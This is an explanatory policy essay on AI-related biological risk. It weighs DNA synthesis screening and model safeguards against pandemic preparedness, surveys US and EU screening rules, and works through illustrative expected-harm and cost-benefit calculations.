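Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, thinks the near-term risk from AI resembles natural pandemics and older kinds of weapons programme, which governments already know. AI tools are better than experts at some design tasks, but in Kaelber's view they can't invent an entirely new virus or replace the supplies a laboratory needs. If AI mostly adds to familiar threats, defences against familiar viruses will cover most of the danger.

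Kaelber also doubts that stronger safeguards on AI models, or slower development of the most advanced models, would prevent biological threats as well as they might prevent cyberattacks. Specialised design tools matter more in biology than chatbots do. These tools also have medical uses, and Kaelber expects them to produce cures before they cause harm, so restricting them could also lead to deaths. Many of the tools can no longer be recalled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

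Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about AI risks in general. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when malicious people have access to such models. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that governments concentrate on changing AI systems and controlling access to them, and should do more to help society cope with their effects.

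Resilience may not be neglected for much longer. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But that label could cover much besides hospitals and vaccines, and American public health agencies have meanwhile been losing money and staff.

### The case for prevention

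Most preparedness helps only after people are infected, and some of them may die before even a fast response reaches them. If preventing misuse stops an outbreak from starting, it avoids all of the deaths and school closures that outbreak would have caused. Prevention also protects countries equally well whether or not they can make their own vaccines.

Advocates of prevention pay particular attention to synthetic DNA because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the non-profit Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate researchers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

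The evidence on uplift gives this approach some support. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks. In the 2026 study of biology tasks on computers, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from LLMs in the laboratory. If AI has made the digital part of the work easier and the physical part is still hard, it makes sense to guard the physical part.

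Raj Panjabi, a former head of biosecurity at the White House, writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that someone with an AI-generated plan would still need synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. He says governments should strengthen these barriers while they last.

Forecasters also expect prevention to work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, their median risk estimate fell most of the way back to its baseline when they assumed AI safeguards and mandatory screening. But that forecast also assumed that companies kept their most advanced models proprietary, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to stay widely available. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped", and say they would then give it lower priority.

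The two sides partly agree. Kaelber is relatively calm about AI partly because attackers would still depend on the biological supply chain, but that dependence is also the best reason to screen purchases from it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports screening but considers it only one tool among many, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

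The main disagreement is about how long prevention will keep working. People who expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do will want to spend more on response, while those who think the supply of DNA will remain a bottleneck for years can reasonably put screening DNA orders first, since it could prevent an outbreak altogether.

### What the law requires

AI safeguards are meant to stop models from giving dangerous biological help and to control who can use the most capable versions. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But the accord is voluntary, and Panjabi points out that companies still largely choose their own safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

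Rules on synthetic DNA have gone further. On 5 November the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that required it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests.

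The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. That is a large gap in a defence against terrorists, because they are unlikely to have federal research grants. Some suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy. Wang quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who is concerned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of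 enough money.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to all DNA suppliers. Panjabi wrote in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Major American DNA suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, because companies that screen orders now have to compete with companies that don't.

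The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for synthesis equipment, and set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* page explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the law. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June 2026.

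*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have an incentive to meet them. But American law doesn't currently require the screening that the forecasters assumed, and the European requirement is still a proposal.

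### The case for layers

A third group argues that governments shouldn't rely mainly on either approach. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes the resulting series of defences, which starts with controls on AI models, continues through DNA suppliers and other services, and ends with detection and response. Participants considered safeguards on models "necessary but insufficient", and preparedness critical because prevention can fail. Some described early detection as a "no-regret" investment that would reduce harm in many emergencies.

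Chan and colleagues also recommend several lines of defence, with heavier responsibilities for developers of more capable systems. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote a chapter to prevention, even though their strategy has "resilience" in its name.

Layered defense is easy to agree on because the principle doesn't specify how to divide a budget. The Federation of American Scientists lists five policy options: faster testing of AI models, more research, stronger DNA screening, controlled access to risky AI capabilities, and better coordination in government. None of them would fund vaccines, hospitals or protective equipment. An advocate of resilience could fairly complain that the list leaves out preparedness even though the layered approach includes it.

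Several weak layers can also create false confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) called the American biosecurity governance system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. If that is right, the last layer needs a lot of work before anyone can rely on it to catch what the others miss.

Panjabi proposes connecting the layers by agreeing in advance on what evidence should lead to what action. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already settled on sustained spread between people as the sign of a possible pandemic. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and decided to wait. Panjabi wants similar triggers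 for AI. For example, evidence that AI had helped someone without advanced training overcome problems that used to need an expert would trigger independent tests of models before release.

### A break-even calculation

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median forecast of annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. By a rough calculation, preparedness alone would have to cut the harm from each epidemic by 80% to offset that fivefold increase.

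For a rough measure of what added preparedness might do, one can use the 26.7% fewer deaths that Boyd and colleagues associated with 10 more points on the GHS Index, for a non-island country starting at 100 per 100,000. Applying that reduction to the higher probability gives

5 × (1 − 0.267) ≈ 3.7

Expected harm would still be about 3.7 times its starting level. The table also includes the institute's scenario in which half of non-experts can make a living virus. Only that scenario has a forecast for safeguards and screening.

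| Scenario | Yearly probability | Harm per epidemic | Expected harm (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3% | 100% | 1.0 |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 100% | 5.0 |
| AI matches top virologists; 10 more index points | 1.5% | 73.3% | 3.7 |
| Half of non-experts can make a virus | 1.25% | 100% | 4.2 |
| Half of non-experts; 10 more index points | 1.25% | 73.3% | 3.1 |
| Half of non-experts; safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 100% | 1.3 |
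| Half of non-experts; safeguards, screening and 10 more index points | 0.4% | 73.3% | 1.0 |

Only the combination in the last row brings expected harm back to its starting level. Preparedness can offset a small rise in probability much more easily than a large one, which is probably the best argument for using both prevention and preparedness.

A country that began with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 would need about 42 more index points to offset the fivefold rise without prevention. The advanced economies in Jang and colleagues' study averaged 57.9 points, so a typical one would need a nearly perfect score.

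This is an illustration and not a forecast, for several reasons:

- The index figure is an association, so raising a score by 10 points might save far fewer lives than the calculation assumes, or more.
- The forecasts are uncertain. Parry and colleagues' later panel still gave a median of 0.3%, and if the probability hasn't risen there is nothing to offset.
- Epidemics vary enormously in size. The forecast counts one with 150,000 deaths the same as one with 15 million, and a reduction that holds for COVID-19 might not hold for something much worse.
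- Existing preparedness is already in the baseline. The experts knew that hospitals, laboratories and vaccine makers existed when they gave their forecasts, so only improvements can count towards the reduction.

The calculation also leaves out one benefit of preparedness. A better response could keep an outbreak below the forecast's threshold of 100,000 deaths, which would lower the forecast probability.

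The comparison is also unfair because the prevention rows show the effect if governments and companies adopted a whole package of policies, while the preparedness rows show the effect of one modest improvement. A proven 100-day vaccine, with the factories to supply it, might reduce harm by much more than 26.7%.

### Why natural outbreaks change the comparison

The table includes only epidemics that people cause. Most preparedness also works against viruses that spread from animals to people, which DNA screening does nothing to stop.

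Suppose, with invented numbers, that every major epidemic kills 1 million people, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a natural one and a 1.25% chance of a human-caused one. Expected deaths are then 20,000 a year from natural epidemics and 12,500 from human-caused ones. Preparedness again prevents 26.7% of deaths from either kind, while preventing misuse lowers the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic to 0.4%.

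| Policy | Natural deaths prevented a year | Human-caused deaths prevented a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 5,300 | 3,300 | about 8,700 |
| Prevention | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Both | 5,300 | 9,600 | about 14,900 |

Preventing misuse does far more to reduce the harm from human-caused epidemics, but preparedness saves about as many lives across all epidemics. The better choice therefore depends on whether a government wants to offset the risk that AI adds or to save the most lives from epidemics of any kind. A health ministry would usually want to save the most lives, while an agency responsible for AI might care more about offsetting the added risk.

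Preparedness and prevention together provide a much larger benefit than either does alone. The combined benefit is less than the sum of their separate benefits, because preparedness can't save people from an epidemic that prevention has already stopped.

Preparedness is also a safer investment when forecasts about AI are so uncertain, because it helps against natural outbreaks too. If AI turned out to add no risk, preparedness in this example would still save more than 5,300 lives a year from natural epidemics, as well as some from human-caused epidemics that would have happened anyway. AI safeguards would bring much less benefit for their cost. Governments can also learn from recurring natural outbreaks whether a vaccine programme or testing network works, whereas a successful safeguard may leave little evidence that it prevented anything.

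Prevention compares better again if deliberate epidemics could be much deadlier than natural ones. With the same probabilities, a human-caused epidemic that killed 10 million people would account for 125,000 expected deaths a year. Prevention would avert 85,000 of those deaths, while preparedness would avert about 39,000 across natural and human-caused epidemics combined. Much of the disagreement over priorities may come from different assumptions about the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence.

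### What economists have estimated

Economists who study the costs and benefits of preparedness have to put a value on the deaths it prevents. They usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life. The net benefit of a programme is then

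net benefit = (deaths prevented × value of a life) + income losses avoided − cost

David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion. Their estimate included deaths, which they valued at $7 million each, as well as long-term illness, harm to mental health and lost output. W. Kip Viscusi estimated the worldwide cost of COVID-19 deaths in the first half of 2020 at $3.5 trillion. He valued an American life at $11 million and adjusted that figure for average income in other countries.

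These studies estimate the cost of a pandemic, so they show how much preventing one completely would be worth. The value of a real programme also depends on how likely a pandemic is and how much of the damage the programme would avoid. If a pandemic that costs the United States $16 trillion has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $320 billion a year, and a programme that avoids a tenth of it is worth up to $32 billion a year. If the chance is 1% and the programme avoids only a twentieth of the loss, it is worth up to $8 billion a year. Even that would fund a lot of preparedness; Snyder-Beattie's proposed stockpile of 30 million respirators, for example, would cost less than $500 million in total.

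Righetti applies a similar method to AI. In the main scenario, the rise in risk from lone attackers would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. Reducing the harm by 26.7% would then be worth about $27 billion a year, and a safeguard that prevented the whole rise would be worth the full $100 billion. Both figures depend on capabilities that the Active Site trial didn't find in mid-2025 models.

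The monetary value placed on each life affects who appears to benefit. In Viscusi's estimate, the United States had 25% of the deaths but 41% of the monetary cost, because people with higher incomes can pay more to reduce their risks. By this method, a programme that saves 1,000 people in rich countries looks better than one that saves 1,000 people in poor countries for the same price.

Some economists therefore prefer social welfare analysis, which gives more weight to gains and losses among people who are worse off. It also accounts for who pays, so a programme scores better if rich countries fund it than if poor countries do. This method would strengthen the case for spending on preparedness in countries that have few laboratories and import most of their vaccines.
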